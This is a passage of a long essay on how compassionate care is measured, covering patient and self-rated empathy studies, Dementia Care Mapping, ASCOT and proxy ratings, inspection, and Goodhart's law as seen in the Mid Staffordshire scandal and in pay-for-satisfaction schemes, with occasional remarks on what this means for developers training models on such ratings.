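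Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, compared how 51 doctors in Brazil rated their own empathy with how 945 of their patients rated it. The doctors used two scales. For each doctor, 18 to 25 patients filled in the CARE measure and a shorter patient scale, and the researchers averaged their answers. Total scores on the scale designed for doctors had a correlation of 0.01 with the CARE measure and 0.23 with the shorter scale, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

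With 51 doctors, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to count as significant, so the 0.23 could reflect a modest link that the study was too small to confirm. The 0.01 looks much more like no link. The part of the doctors' scale on taking the patient's perspective did correlate with the shorter patient scale, at 0.30. But the researchers made more than a dozen such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result like that.

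There are few earlier studies, and they mostly agree. Bernardo and colleagues found two small studies, of 27 and 29 doctors, that reported no significant correlation between doctors' self-ratings and patients' ratings, and one of 36 doctors and 90 patients that did. A few others used standardised patients, people trained to play a patient the same way each time, and found no significant correlation between their ratings and the self-ratings of doctors or medical students. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the doctor's experience.

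Doctors may misjudge themselves. They may also be answering a different question from patients, since doctors describe what they are like in general and patients describe one appointment. Even the two scales filled in by the same patients correlated at only 0.56. Patients' ratings also depend on more than the doctor's manner. Scores on the CARE measure averaged 43.5 in the private clinic and 38.2 in the public one, where doctors may have had less time for each patient.

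Some researchers still rely on self-ratings. *Compassion in healthcare*, a review of the literature, describes a programme meant to help ward teams give more compassionate care. Its evaluators measured success by asking the nurses about their own empathy, because they knew of no adequate compassion scale. A carer who believes she comforted a widow well may be right, but her belief is weak evidence of how the widow felt. A developer makes a similar mistake by asking a model whether its reply was caring, or by training it on conversations that carers chose as their own best.

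### What the ratings predict

Boss, MacInnis and colleagues (2024), in *What role does compassion have on quality care ratings?*, analysed a survey of 4,501 people who had been to emergency departments in Alberta, Canada. Scores on the Sinclair questionnaire had a correlation of 0.76 with patients' overall rating of their care from 0 to 10. In a statistical model built in steps, age, health and similar facts explained 9 per cent of the variation in the overall ratings. Adding patients' reports of how long they waited, how doctors and nurses communicated and a few other things raised this to about 45 per cent, and adding compassion raised it to 65 per cent. Compassion predicted the ratings better than any other variable.

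Patients rated compassion and the quality of care in the same survey, so a general feeling that the visit had gone well could have raised both ratings. The link between them may therefore overstate how much of what patients mean by good care is compassion. The estimated effect of nurses' communication fell by nearly two-thirds once the model included compassion, which suggests that patients may have answered both sets of questions from much the same impression. Only 23 per cent of the people approached took part, and a survey at a single point in time can't show whether compassion made the care seem better or a quick recovery made the staff seem kinder. *Development and validation of a tool to measure patient assessment* (2019) reports a lower correlation, 0.52, between a five-item compassion scale and overall satisfaction.

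Links with health are weaker. Among Sinclair's seriously ill patients, those who reported more compassion were slightly less depressed and had slightly better wellbeing, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.17 in absolute value. Compassion scores had no significant relation to pain, tiredness, anxiety or sleep. Sinclair and colleagues see this as a strength, because it suggests that patients weren't just reporting how ill they felt. It also means that a high score is very weak evidence that a patient's pain is under control.

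Bernardo and colleagues mention studies in which doctors who rated themselves as more empathetic had patients with better-controlled cholesterol and fewer complications of diabetes. These were associations too, and such doctors may differ in other ways. But they suggest that the patient's impression isn't the only thing worth measuring. A doctor might think carefully about a patient's life and adjust the treatment to suit it without seeming especially warm.

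### Ceilings, allowances and expectations

Patients tend to give high ratings. Cox, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *From 'Little Things' to 'Seagulls'*, asked 60 patients on two Australian hospital wards to complete the Sinclair questionnaire about their doctors, their nurses and any other professionals they had met, such as physiotherapists. The median score was 4.5 out of 5. Researchers call it a ceiling effect when so many answers are near the top of a scale that it can no longer separate good from very good. If a ward with scores this high improved, its scores could rise only slightly.

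The same patients had plenty to criticise when they could use their own words. One compared doctors to "a flock of seagulls" that fly in, squawk at you and leave. Cox and colleagues also interviewed 20 other patients or their carers, and one of them remembered having a panic attack while the nurse looked at a computer and said everything was under control. People in both groups made allowances for busy staff. Someone who had waited six hours on a trolley called it "a governmental thing not a staff thing". That is fair to the staff, but a manager won't learn about the wait unless somebody asks. Gratitude can also keep problems from being reported, as when Noddings's patients tell a nurse she was wonderful because they saw how hard she tried. Sinclair's team recommends that patients who need help with the form get it from someone who isn't looking after them.

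Still, the allowances people make don't hide all dissatisfaction. In Sinclair's second group, residents of long-term care homes gave the lowest scores, averaging 3.97 against 4.39 in acute hospital care and 4.37 in hospices, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age. If people who expect little always gave high marks, these residents' scores should have been high. Grateful nursing-home residents like the one in the argument about adaptive preferences could exist, but they don't seem to be typical.

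Expectations also vary between groups. Chen and colleagues cite interviews with South Asian patients in Canada, which suggested that recent immigrants and older people may expect less compassion because of how staff treated them in their countries of origin. Azimi Khaletabad and colleagues say that care in Iran centres on the physical and technical side, while care in wealthier countries puts more weight on emotional needs. So two patients who give the same score may not have had equally good care.

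Such differences don't by themselves justify adjusting the scores. In Alberta, women reported slightly less compassion than men (by 0.15 of a point), and Indigenous patients slightly less than white patients (by 0.17). These gaps could reflect stricter standards, but Boss and colleagues point to interviews in which First Nations patients described staff using stereotypes about them. A developer who corrected for the lower scores, assuming that some groups are harder to please, might train a model to ignore discrimination. Boss and colleagues would like compassion scores to count towards hospital ratings, but this would also give hospitals a reason to raise the scores by whatever means worked.

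### What a reliable score specifies

The reliability figures are evidence that compassion is definite enough to measure, since patients answering at random wouldn't give the same answers the next day. Patients' ratings are fairly stable, so a reward model could learn to predict them.

These figures compare each patient with herself, though. Because each patient rated her own carers, they don't show that two patients would give identical care the same score. To test this, researchers would have to show many people the same encounter. *Compassion assessment instruments in palliative care* (Gomes, Marcelino and Capelas, 2025) describes a study that came close, in which 210 women watched filmed consultations about advanced breast cancer. The two versions gave the same medical information, but in one the doctor added words and touches of support. A later trial used the scale from that study and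 found that whether the doctor dressed formally or casually made no difference to how compassionate 105 cancer patients thought the doctor was.

Experiments like these can show which parts of care matter on average, but the comments that Cox and colleagues collected suggest why those parts may never add up to a set of rules. Patients said that humour was essential to good care, but one resented nurses who laughed together while ignoring the patients. Several valued a hug or a gentle touch, but the patient who disliked the laughter also disliked nurses sitting on the bed without permission. One was won over by a bowl of porridge that arrived hot, five minutes after he asked for it. Staff who followed a rule to joke, touch people and bring porridge would draw some of the complaints along with some of the praise.

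In *Item development for a patient reported measure of compassionate healthcare*, Chatburn (2024) argues that many existing measures leave it unclear what compassionate care looks like in practice, and aims to develop a questionnaire about observable actions. A list of such actions would be much easier to train a model on. But a carer can perform every action on the list without the patient feeling understood, which is the problem that led Sinclair's team to give up counting.

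The widow can reliably judge whether someone "really understood my needs" without being able to say what earned that rating. The questionnaire shows how compassionate a client found a past visit, provided she is able to answer. A developer could use it to learn which of two kitchen assistants widows prefer to live with, but it doesn't help the assistant decide whether to mention the fridge when the widow says she has eaten.

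## Assessing care when the person cannot report on it

Many people with advanced dementia, a profound learning disability or no speech can't answer a questionnaire like Sinclair's. They rely on care more than almost anyone, but a developer who trains on stated preferences has no data from them.

Ten years later, the widow lives in a care home with advanced dementia and speaks only a few words. She can no longer tell a carer whether she has eaten. Dementia researchers have tried two ways to assess care in such cases. Someone who knows the person answers on their behalf, or a trained observer watches the person and judges the care from what happens.

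### Kitwood's account of personhood

Tom Kitwood, a psychologist at the University of Bradford, thought that how people treat someone with dementia affects how she fares, in addition to the effects of the disease. He described personhood as a "standing or status" that people give to one another. In his account, unlike in the recognition claim, the carer does the recognising, so the widow can have that status without knowing who the carer is.

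*Dementia Care Mapping National Strategy* (Davies Abbott, 2022), a plan for Welsh health services, lists the needs that Kitwood thought other people must help to meet. They are comfort, attachment, identity, occupation and inclusion, with love, meaning unconditional acceptance, at the centre. Kitwood and his colleague Kathleen Bredin also listed visible signs of well-being, such as showing pleasure, helping others and starting a conversation, and of ill-being, such as boredom, physical discomfort and being left alone in distress.

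Observers can bring expectations to such signs. In *Dementia Reconsidered*, Kitwood tells of an agency that asked for photographs of people with dementia at a day centre. The agency rejected the photographs because the people didn't look disturbed and agonised enough to arouse public concern.

### How an observer maps care

Kitwood and Bredin turned these ideas into Dementia Care Mapping in the early 1990s. An observer, called a mapper, first briefs the staff, then watches up to five residents for up to six hours. Mappers stay in shared rooms and never watch anyone being washed or taken to the toilet. Afterwards they analyse the record, report to the staff without naming individual carers, and help them plan changes.

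For each five-minute period, the mapper gives each resident two codes. The first is one of 23 letters for what the resident was mainly doing, such as F for eating or drinking. *A Pilot Study of the Impact of NHS Patient Transportation* (Roberts, Curran and colleagues, 2010) lists all 23 and sorts them by their potential to let a person feel well. Most have high potential, including sleep. Watching passively (B) has moderate potential, while being withdrawn (C) or trying to communicate without getting a response (U) has low potential.

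The second code combines mood and engagement in one number, on a scale from +5 to −5 with no zero. A score of +5 means very happy or deeply absorbed, +3 means content or considerably engaged, and +1 means neutral in mood or alert to the surroundings. A score of −1 means small signs of unhappiness, or withdrawal, −3 means considerable distress, and −5 means great distress.

Mappers also write down what staff do whenever it seems to support or undermine the person. They sort these actions into 17 supportive kinds, called personal enhancers, and 17 undermining kinds, called personal detractions. *Personal detractors* (Forester-Morgan and Mould, 2021) defines withholding, for example, as refusing attention that someone asks for or failing to meet an evident need for contact. Its companion worksheet, *Positive enhancers*, includes warmth and a relaxed pace. In a training example from Pavilion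 Publishing's *Personal detractors in practice* (2021), a carer offers a woman another spoonful while food is still pooling in her mouth, which counts as outpacing. When the woman coughs food over her, the carer says the woman did it on purpose, which counts as accusation. Kitwood called such behaviour "malignant social psychology" but didn't think carers usually meant any harm.

Half an hour of the widow's lunch might produce this record:

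| Time | What the mapper sees | Behaviour | Mood and engagement | Staff action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.00 | She watches people come in | B | +1 | |
| 12.05 | She calls out and reaches for a carer, who glances at her and walks on | U | −1 | Detraction: withholding |
| 12.10 | A carer offers the next spoonful before she has swallowed; she grimaces and turns away | F | −3 | Detraction: outpacing |
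| 12.15 | Another carer sits down and waits; she opens her mouth | F | +1 | Enhancer: relaxed pace |
| 12.20 | She takes the spoon herself and smiles at the custard | F | +3 | |
| 12.25 | She strokes the carer's sleeve, and the carer holds her hand | A (interacting) | +3 | Enhancer: warmth |

Her average for the half hour is (1 − 1 − 3 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 6, or about 0.7. If nobody had brought her lunch and she had spent the time calmly watching the door, she would have scored +1 throughout, which is a higher average. The full record would show that she had no lunch, because it would contain no F. A developer who trained on the average alone would lose that information.

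Davies Abbott advises against comparing these averages between maps unless the mapper observes the same person again soon afterwards. The frequency of enhancers and detractions is a better guide to a home's habits. Here there was one of each for every three five-minute periods.

The behaviour codes can also record what a list of tasks misses. When Kittay's daughter Sesha ignored her exercises to watch a leaf fall, a mapper could have recorded this as watching, with a high value for engagement.

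### Whether observers agree

Mappers have to show that they code the same scene alike. According to Roberts and colleagues, they need 70 per cent agreement to evaluate a service and 80 per cent to do research. Percentages like these can flatter a scale if most of the codes are the same. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

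Suppose two mappers each give +1 in 80 per cent of periods and +3 in the rest. They would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which most researchers would consider poor.

Roberts and colleagues cite earlier work with kappas above 0.8. But *Dementia Care Mapping reconsidered* (Thornton, Hatton and Tatham, 2004) reports much lower kappas for an earlier version of the method when used by ordinary care staff, for whom it was designed. In observations of 20 people, kappa fell below 0.6 for 11 of the 25 behaviour codes then in use and for all six values of well-being. The codes also understated how long people spent doing nothing.

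Thornton and colleagues also found that more dependent people had markedly different well-being scores, and concluded that the method couldn't measure well-being separately from dependency. That may go too far, because very dependent people might really be having a worse time or getting worse care. Still, a home can't be judged on its scores without knowing how dependent its residents are.

The current version, the eighth, has clearer codes. Brooker and Surr (2006), in *Dementia Care Mapping (DCM)*, report that its group scores are similar to the seventh's and that mappers prefer it, but neither finding shows that ordinary staff now agree better. Sloane, Brooker and colleagues (2006), in *Dementia Care Mapping as a research instrument*, reviewed data from several teams and also found problems with agreement and little variation in well-being values. They still thought mapping might come closer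 to the perspective of people with dementia than other available measures.

### The EPIC trial

Mapping is meant to improve care as well as record it. *Effectiveness of Dementia Care Mapping™ to reduce agitation in care home residents* (Surr, Holloway and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of whether it does, the EPIC trial in 50 English care homes. The researchers randomly assigned 31 homes to use mapping alongside their usual care and 19 to continue as usual. Two staff members from each mapping home were to take a four-day course and complete three rounds of observation, feedback and planning. An outside expert helped with the first round.

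The main outcome was agitation at 16 months. Agitation is often a sign of an unmet need. Staff who knew the resident rated how often 29 behaviours had occurred, giving a total score between 29 and 203. By 16 months, 312 of the original 726 residents had left the study, 272 of them because they had died. The researchers recruited 261 more residents and analysed 675 in total.

After adjustment, agitation averaged 43.4 in the mapping homes and 45.5 in the others. The 2.1-point difference wasn't statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from 4.7 points lower to 0.4 higher). Surr and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 3 points, and the interval includes a reduction of that size, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. But their other measures gave little reason to expect one. They found no benefit for quality of life or, at 16 months, for the quality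 of staff interactions with residents.

The staff who rated agitation knew whether their home used mapping. Researchers who didn't know also watched residents in shared rooms, and their ratings differed by less than a point between homes that used mapping and homes that didn't. They saw little agitation anywhere, so a difference would have been hard to detect, and many of their observations were missing. Still, the staff ratings may have made mapping look slightly better than it was.

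Many care homes hardly carried out Dementia Care Mapping. Surr, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The Implementation of Dementia Care Mapping in a Randomized Controlled Trial*, report that of 31 homes, 7 completed no full round, 16 completed one, 4 completed two and 4 completed all three. More than half lost at least one mapper, and by the end ten homes had none. Homes that started a round but didn't finish it most often skipped planning what to change.

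Poor implementation could plausibly explain the result, but the trial can't confirm it. The estimated effect in homes that completed at least one round was 2.5 points, hardly more than the overall figure, and too few homes completed more rounds to show what three would achieve. A Dutch trial with 434 residents, *Effects of Dementia-Care Mapping on Residents and Staff of Care Homes*, also relied on the homes' own nurses and found no reduction in agitation. *Exploring the role of external experts in supporting staff* notes that residents did benefit in trials where researchers led the mapping. Care homes can't usually count on researchers to do this.

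### Can a good measure leave care unchanged?

EPIC tested a chain of steps in which staff had to observe well, explain what they saw, agree on a plan and then find time to follow it. Its result is evidence against that chain working in ordinary care homes, but it is weak evidence about whether the codes describe care correctly, because the codes could be accurate even if staff did not act on them. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, since staff might have become kinder simply from spending six hours watching residents.

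Better records don't guarantee better conduct either. *A comparison of written case notes and the delivery of care* (Davies-Abbott, Daunt and Roberts, 2024) applied the mapping codes to 4,522 entries in case notes from three Welsh dementia wards. Staff received guidance on describing patients respectfully, for instance by giving the context of someone's behaviour instead of calling them "aggressive". The share of entries with undermining language fell from 59 to 28 per cent. Over the same ten months, the share of supportive behaviour that mappers observed rose on two wards but fell from 60 to 53 per cent on the third. There were no comparison wards, so it isn't clear how much of the change was due to the guidance. A developer who scored how a model describes the widow in writing would risk measuring only the wording.

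### ASCOT and the preferences built into it

Instead of scoring what staff do, a developer could score how the widow's life is going. Researchers at the University of Kent designed the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, or ASCOT, to measure the parts of quality of life that social care can affect. It covers eight domains:

- food and drink
- feeling safe
- being clean and comfortable
- having a clean and comfortable home
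- company and a sense of being involved
- occupation, meaning things the person values or enjoys doing
- control over everyday life
- dignity

Each domain has four levels, from an ideal state to high unmet need. Dignity differs from the other domains because it concerns the effect of the care itself. *Dutch translation and cross-cultural validation of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* explains that this domain has two questions. One, a filter, is about how having help at all makes people feel about themselves, and the other is about the way they are helped. The widow might be clean, fed and safe and still score badly on dignity because a carer talks to someone else over her head while washing her.

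Researchers then decide how much each domain counts by surveying members of the public and people who use social care. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* describes two methods for doing this. In best-worst scaling, people pick the best and worst from a set of situations. In a time trade-off, they say how much life they would give up to avoid a poor state. Someone who thinks ten years in that state are worth six in an ideal one gives it a value of 0.6. The preferences of the public and of people who use social care didn't differ substantively.

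According to *Day centres for older people*, the weighted score runs from −0.17 to 1. A score of 1 is the ideal state, 0 is equivalent to being dead, and anything lower counts as worse than dead. Researchers estimate what a service adds by asking people how they would manage without it, scoring their answers, and subtracting that score from their current one.

A leading measure of care outcomes therefore includes preferences, but not the widow's own wishes at a given moment. On the evening when she asked the carer to leave, staying might have improved her score for food and lowered her score for control. The weights set how much each score counts, and they are the same for everyone in the country. *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* (Shiroiwa, Moriyama and colleagues, 2019) reports separate weights for Japan, so identical answers can produce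 different scores there. People with advanced dementia could hardly have taken part in a time trade-off, although its results help determine whether their lives count as worse than death.

The levels still depend partly on what each person wants. The top level for control is having as much of it "as I want", and the ideal for cleanliness is also relative to the person, so two people with different habits can both reach the top. But once the widow can't answer, somebody else has to say what she wants.

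### When relatives or staff answer

In *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*, Rand, Caiels and colleagues (2017) adapted the questionnaire so that a relative or care worker could fill it in as a proxy, which lets studies include people who can't report for themselves. The proxy answers each question twice, once as they think the person would and once from their own point of view. When care home staff filled in the questionnaire for *Exploratory factor analysis and Rasch analysis to assess the structural validity*, their answers on the resident's behalf reflected a single factor, while their own opinions reflected two.

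Proxies also disagree with one another. In *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (2019), Robertson, Cooper and colleagues compared 1,056 pairs of ratings, each from a relative and a staff member, in 86 English care homes. The paired ratings had a correlation of only 0.35. Staff gave slightly higher ratings, with a median of 104 against 101, and relatives were more likely to call a resident's quality of life poor. An earlier review by the same team, *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (2017), found no average difference between relatives and staff among 1,290 ratings. Similar averages do little to show whose rating to believe when a relative and a staff member disagree about a particular resident.

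People with dementia tend to rate their own lives more highly than their proxies do. *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures* (Griffiths, Smith and colleagues, 2019) notes that proxies complete most of the available measures, even though studies of people living at home suggest that proxy reports have limited consistency with self-reports. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) draws on answers from 382 people with dementia, 248 relatives and 124 nurses in Japanese home care. The nurses' ratings were closer to the self-reports than the relatives' were, though the people with dementia answered a different questionnaire from the proxies.

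Researchers can compare a proxy's answers with the person's own only if the person can still give them. The widow no longer can, so nobody can check her daughter's answers this way. The daughter may remember what her mother liked at seventy, while a carer knows what she pushed away this morning. A model trained to predict the answers of one of them would learn that person's view of the widow, including its mistakes.

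### Observation by inspectors

Inspectors have to judge homes where many residents can't tell them much. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) uses SOFI 2, the second version of the Short Observational Framework for Inspection, which is a shorter tool related to mapping. CQC developed the tool with the University of Bradford, according to its *Short observational framework for inspection*. Inspectors first used it for people with dementia or severe learning disabilities, and now use it for anyone who has difficulty communicating.

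According to Care Inspectorate Wales (2023), whose inspectors also use SOFI 2, an inspector watches one to five people and usually makes a record every five minutes. The record covers how content each person seems, whether they are engaged with an activity or other people, and how good any contact with staff is. In the widow's dining room, an inspector could see her call out and the carer walk on, even if every chart in the office showed that she had eaten lunch.

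The inspector doesn't work for the home and has less reason than its staff to excuse what happens there. But Care Inspectorate Wales calls the result a snapshot, and staff who see an inspector may sit with residents more than usual. Good care seen during the half hour is therefore weaker evidence about the home than bad care would be.

### What conduct and bodily response can show

Trained observers can judge care most reliably when they see both an action and the person's response to it. In the ambulance study, Roberts and colleagues describe a passenger with dementia who was anxiously turning a book over in her hands. The driver talked to her about it, and within ten minutes her score rose from −1 to +3. On the way home nobody spoke to her, and she showed clear signs of anxiety for 35 minutes, until the observer intervened. The observer could see that conversation helped this passenger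 and that its absence left her distressed, though one case can't show that conversation always helps.

Observers can judge the pace of a meal and whether a carer notices when someone turns away. They can also see whether the carer then adjusts, which is most of what Tronto means by responsiveness. None of this requires the widow to speak or to know that she is receiving care. If Kittay is right that a body can take up care, an observer might see signs of that uptake in a relaxed hand or an open mouth.

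It is much harder to tell why someone responds as she does. A resident who sits quietly may be content, or may have learned that nobody comes when she calls. If she turns away from a spoon, she may be full, her tooth may hurt or the food may be too hot. A carer can test some of these explanations by waiting, checking her mouth or offering something cooler, and an observer can watch what happens next. Other explanations depend on her past. She may be waiting because she never started a meal until her husband had sat down, but a mapper who has just met her will record only that she isn't eating.

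## What happens to care when its measures become targets

The observer in the widow's dining room has no reason to record anything except what she sees. If the home's income depended on the scores she gave, staff would have a reason to behave differently while she watched, and a manager might press her to score generously.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

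### How a score comes apart from care

Suppose a home-care agency employs three carers, whose visits last 20, 30 and 40 minutes respectively. Each spends half the visit on work the agency can log, such as heating food, and half on work it can't, such as finding out why a client isn't eating. Let m be the logged minutes and u the unlogged minutes, and suppose the care is worth √(m × u), so that neither kind of work is worth much without the other. The agency scores each carer by m. The scores are 10, 15 and 20, and so are the values of the care. A researcher who tested the score would find that it tracked good care perfectly.

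The agency then starts paying by the score, and the carer with 30 minutes spends 27 of them on logged work, leaving 3 for the rest. Her score rises from 15 to 27, while the value of her care falls to √(27 × 3) = 9. If the other two carry on as before, she now has the highest score of the three even though her care is the worst.

The harm depends on the formula. If the two kinds of work added up, she could divide the half hour however she liked without making the care worse. If she had been spending half of each visit on her phone, a target for logged work would probably improve the care.

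A score can also rise without any change in the work. The carer can spend ten minutes on a visit and record 27. If the score is the widow's rating, the carer can stand beside her while she fills in the form, or mention that a low mark could get the carer fired. The widow's rating then reflects her kindness or fear as well as the visit.

### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2008, staff at Stafford Hospital in England left patients in soiled bedding for long periods and failed to feed them or help them eat. Inspectors from the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, visited unannounced in February 2008 and found too few nurses at night, unanswered buzzers, patients without pain relief and elderly people whom nobody helped to the toilet. The inspectors had to save one patient from falling out of bed. Robert Francis led two inquiries, and the second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation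 Trust Public Inquiry (2013), examined why the wider National Health Service (NHS) had failed to stop the neglect.

The trust that ran the hospital was trying to meet national waiting-time targets, balance its budget and become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence. One of the targets limited waits in accident and emergency to four hours. Helene Donnelly, a staff nurse there, complained in 2007 that senior nurses had asked her to falsify patients' times. She told the inquiry that she had gone along with this when a patient had already been treated and was only five or ten minutes over, but had refused when patients were 20 or 30 minutes over and nobody had seen them yet.

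The nurse in charge of a shift with too many late patients had to explain them at a meeting the next morning. Staff told an internal investigation that they also avoided breaching the target by moving patients to the Clinical Decisions Unit. Inspectors later found that this unit had very few staff and didn't monitor patients adequately, so a transfer could satisfy the target and leave the patient worse off. The inquiry accepted Donnelly's account as broadly true of the department, but made no finding against the individual nurses she named, whom it hadn't called to give evidence.

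Francis put the main blame on the trust's board, which didn't listen enough to patients and staff and tolerated poor standards. He concluded that the board failed partly because it put waiting-time targets, financial balance and foundation status ahead of acceptable care.

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry accepted that well-designed and properly monitored targets can bring patients considerable benefit. It described the bullying in A&E as an unintended consequence of pressure that managers had passed down the hierarchy. It did not find a culture of bullying at the Department of Health, where the targets came from. Hansard's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)* (2013) records the Prime Minister, David Cameron, telling MPs that the inquiry's report blamed no specific policy, though he also said the trust had pursued top-down targets at the expense of safety.

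Francis wanted the department to state that patient safety came before any performance requirement. He also wanted managers to stop hinting that people's careers would suffer, except for misconduct or serious incompetence. Under his proposals a hospital could keep the four-hour target, but a nurse would no longer have to fear what would happen to her if she missed it. Separating the target from the threat seems right, although it is hard to maintain. The BBC's *Robert Francis* reports that a year later frontline staff still felt pressure to meet targets.

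### The measures that gave warning

Some figures from Stafford did show that something was wrong. In a 2003 survey of A&E patients, the trust ranked in the bottom fifth of trusts on 14 of 34 questions, and in the next survey on 23 of 40. In 2006, 47 per cent of staff who answered a survey said they wouldn't want to be treated in their own hospital. Death rates were also high.

The trust explained away much of this. The minutes of one meeting recorded only the positive results of the staff survey, and managers attributed the death rates to coding errors. Bruce Keogh, then the NHS's medical director, told the inquiry that people shown unwelcome figures usually say first that the data are wrong, then that the analysis is wrong, and only then try to sort out the problem.

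Surveys were also slow and could be falsely reassuring. One witness said that results arrived six to nine months after a survey, which covered treatment from some months before that. In the first three months of 2008, A&E patients' answers put the trust in the bottom fifth on only 11 of 38 questions, which looked like an improvement. At the time, inspectors were finding patients without pain relief elsewhere in the hospital.

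Meanwhile the trust appeared to meet most of the regulator's standards, which relied mostly on hospitals assessing themselves. It became a foundation trust on 1 February 2008, weeks before the regulator opened a formal investigation. According to Francis, the truth came out partly because people finally took the death rates seriously, but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

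### Intentional rounding

The inquiry recommended regular ward rounds so that nurses would talk more with patients and their families. People soon took this to mean intentional rounding, an American method in which a nurse checks on every patient every hour or two. The nurse opens with a set phrase and asks about the "4 Ps": whether the patient is comfortably positioned, has personal needs such as the toilet, is in pain, and can reach their belongings. The nurse then asks if there is anything else, says when someone will return, and fills in a form.

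Cameron had already called for hourly rounds in January 2012, and the Chief Nursing Officer supported him. Sims, Leamy and colleagues (2020), in *The delivery of compassionate nursing care in a tick-box culture*, report that a few hospitals adopted rounding before the inquiry reported, but most did so mainly because of its report. The government didn't consult the profession or issue guidelines. Seven hospitals tried the method early so that others could learn from them, but the report on their experience appeared in August 2013, after most of the others had started.

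In *Intentional rounding in hospital wards to improve regular interaction and engagement*, Harris, Sims and colleagues (2019) carried out a realist evaluation, which asks what about a practice works, for whom and in what circumstances. They surveyed English hospital trusts, nearly all of which had adopted some form of rounding, then studied six wards in three hospitals through observation, interviews and ward data. Nurses documented most rounds but often didn't follow the full protocol. They fitted the checks in among other work and were frequently interrupted. Harris and colleagues concluded that the evidence for rounding as English hospitals practised it was very weak.

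Sims and colleagues give a fuller account of the interviews with 50 nurses and managers, 34 patients and 28 relatives. Nurses said that rounding made them speak to patients more often, and some thought it reassured people that nobody had forgotten them. Rounding didn't improve the conversations. Most patients and relatives hadn't known that it was taking place. They valued humour, friendliness and a quick response, none of which is prominent in the protocol.

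Nurses valued the form mainly as proof that they had done their job, in case someone later accused them of neglect. Wanting this proof is reasonable after Stafford, but it serves the nurse more than the patient. Some managers also worried that the 4 Ps covered only physical needs. One director of nursing wanted nurses who could spot what would make the difference for a particular patient.

Interviews can't show whether rounding prevented falls or thirst, and the nurse in charge of each ward advised the researchers on which patients to approach. Several nurses also thought a checklist might help in a hospital where staff were neglecting patients, even though it added little to the care they themselves gave. They may be right, since a nurse who has to check whether a patient can reach her water will sometimes find that the patient can't.

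The widow's evening shows how a form can fail even when the carer fills it in honestly. If the agency required a tick beside "Has the client eaten?", the carer would ask, the widow would say yes, and the carer would tick the box. The box would give the carer a reason to accept the answer without looking further, and the agency would have a record that all is well.

### Paying for satisfaction

American hospitals adopted rounding mainly to raise their patient-experience scores, which affected their funding. Since 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has tied a small part of its hospital payments to measures that include these scores. Paying for higher scores might be a simple way to get better care if patients' ratings closely tracked the quality of care.

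*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) is the best-known evidence used by opponents of such payments. It compared the quarter of adults most satisfied with their doctors with the quarter least satisfied, using a national survey of about 52,000 American adults. In the following year, the most satisfied spent about 9 per cent more on health care and had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission. In a longer follow-up of part of the sample, their risk of dying was 26 per cent higher.

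One explanation for the link between higher patient satisfaction and higher mortality is that doctors please patients by giving them tests and drugs they don't need. Another is that seriously ill people see more of their doctors and come to like them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health, and the link grew stronger when they left out the sickest people. But a survey can't record everything a doctor knows about a frail patient, so illness may still explain part of the link.

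Xu and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same survey, separating deaths that good medical care might have prevented from other deaths. The link between satisfaction and mortality was significant for the other deaths and for all deaths together, but not for the preventable deaths, where one would expect it if doctors were harming patients by indulging them. Of the five questions about care, only the one on whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient was significantly linked to mortality, and doctors may well spend more time with people who are dying. More than half of the respondents also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so "satisfied patients" were not a stable group.

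Across a wider body of evidence, however, better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. In a systematic review of 55 studies, Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) found that positive associations outnumbered findings of no association by more than three to one, and that negative ones were rare. These associations don't establish a cause, since a well-staffed hospital may be both kinder and safer. Still, they make it hard to argue that pleasing patients generally conflicts with treating them well.

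Neither Fenton's study nor Doyle's review tested what happens when payment depends on scores. Goodhart warned against relying on correlations that held before a measure became a target. Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017, *Health Affairs*) studied Medicare's scheme itself. They found that patients' experience of hospitals had improved modestly, but found no evidence that the payments had produced meaningful gains. The payments were small, so this doesn't show how hospitals would respond to larger ones.

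The risk is easier to see in single decisions. *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (Jerant, Fenton and colleagues, 2018) examined about 1,300 visits to family doctors. Patients were less satisfied when a doctor refused a referral, a painkiller, some other new drug or a laboratory test, though refusing certain other requests made no significant difference. Some of those refusals were presumably good care. A doctor whose pay depended on satisfaction would have a reason to agree, or to learn to refuse in a way that keeps the patient's trust, as Noddings recommends. A manager couldn't tell from the score alone which of these the doctor had done.

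### Training and choosing carers

A hospital can also try to make its carers more empathetic without setting targets for their scores. *Interventions to cultivate physician empathy* (Kelm, Womer and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 64 studies of programmes for doctors and medical students, of which 42 reported a significant increase in empathy. Much of this evidence is weak. Nearly half of the studies relied on self-reports, and only six used reports from patients. Thirty measured empathy within a day of the programme's end. In one study, students injected each other with salt water to learn how patients feel. Their empathy rose, but a comparison between the groups showed no gain.

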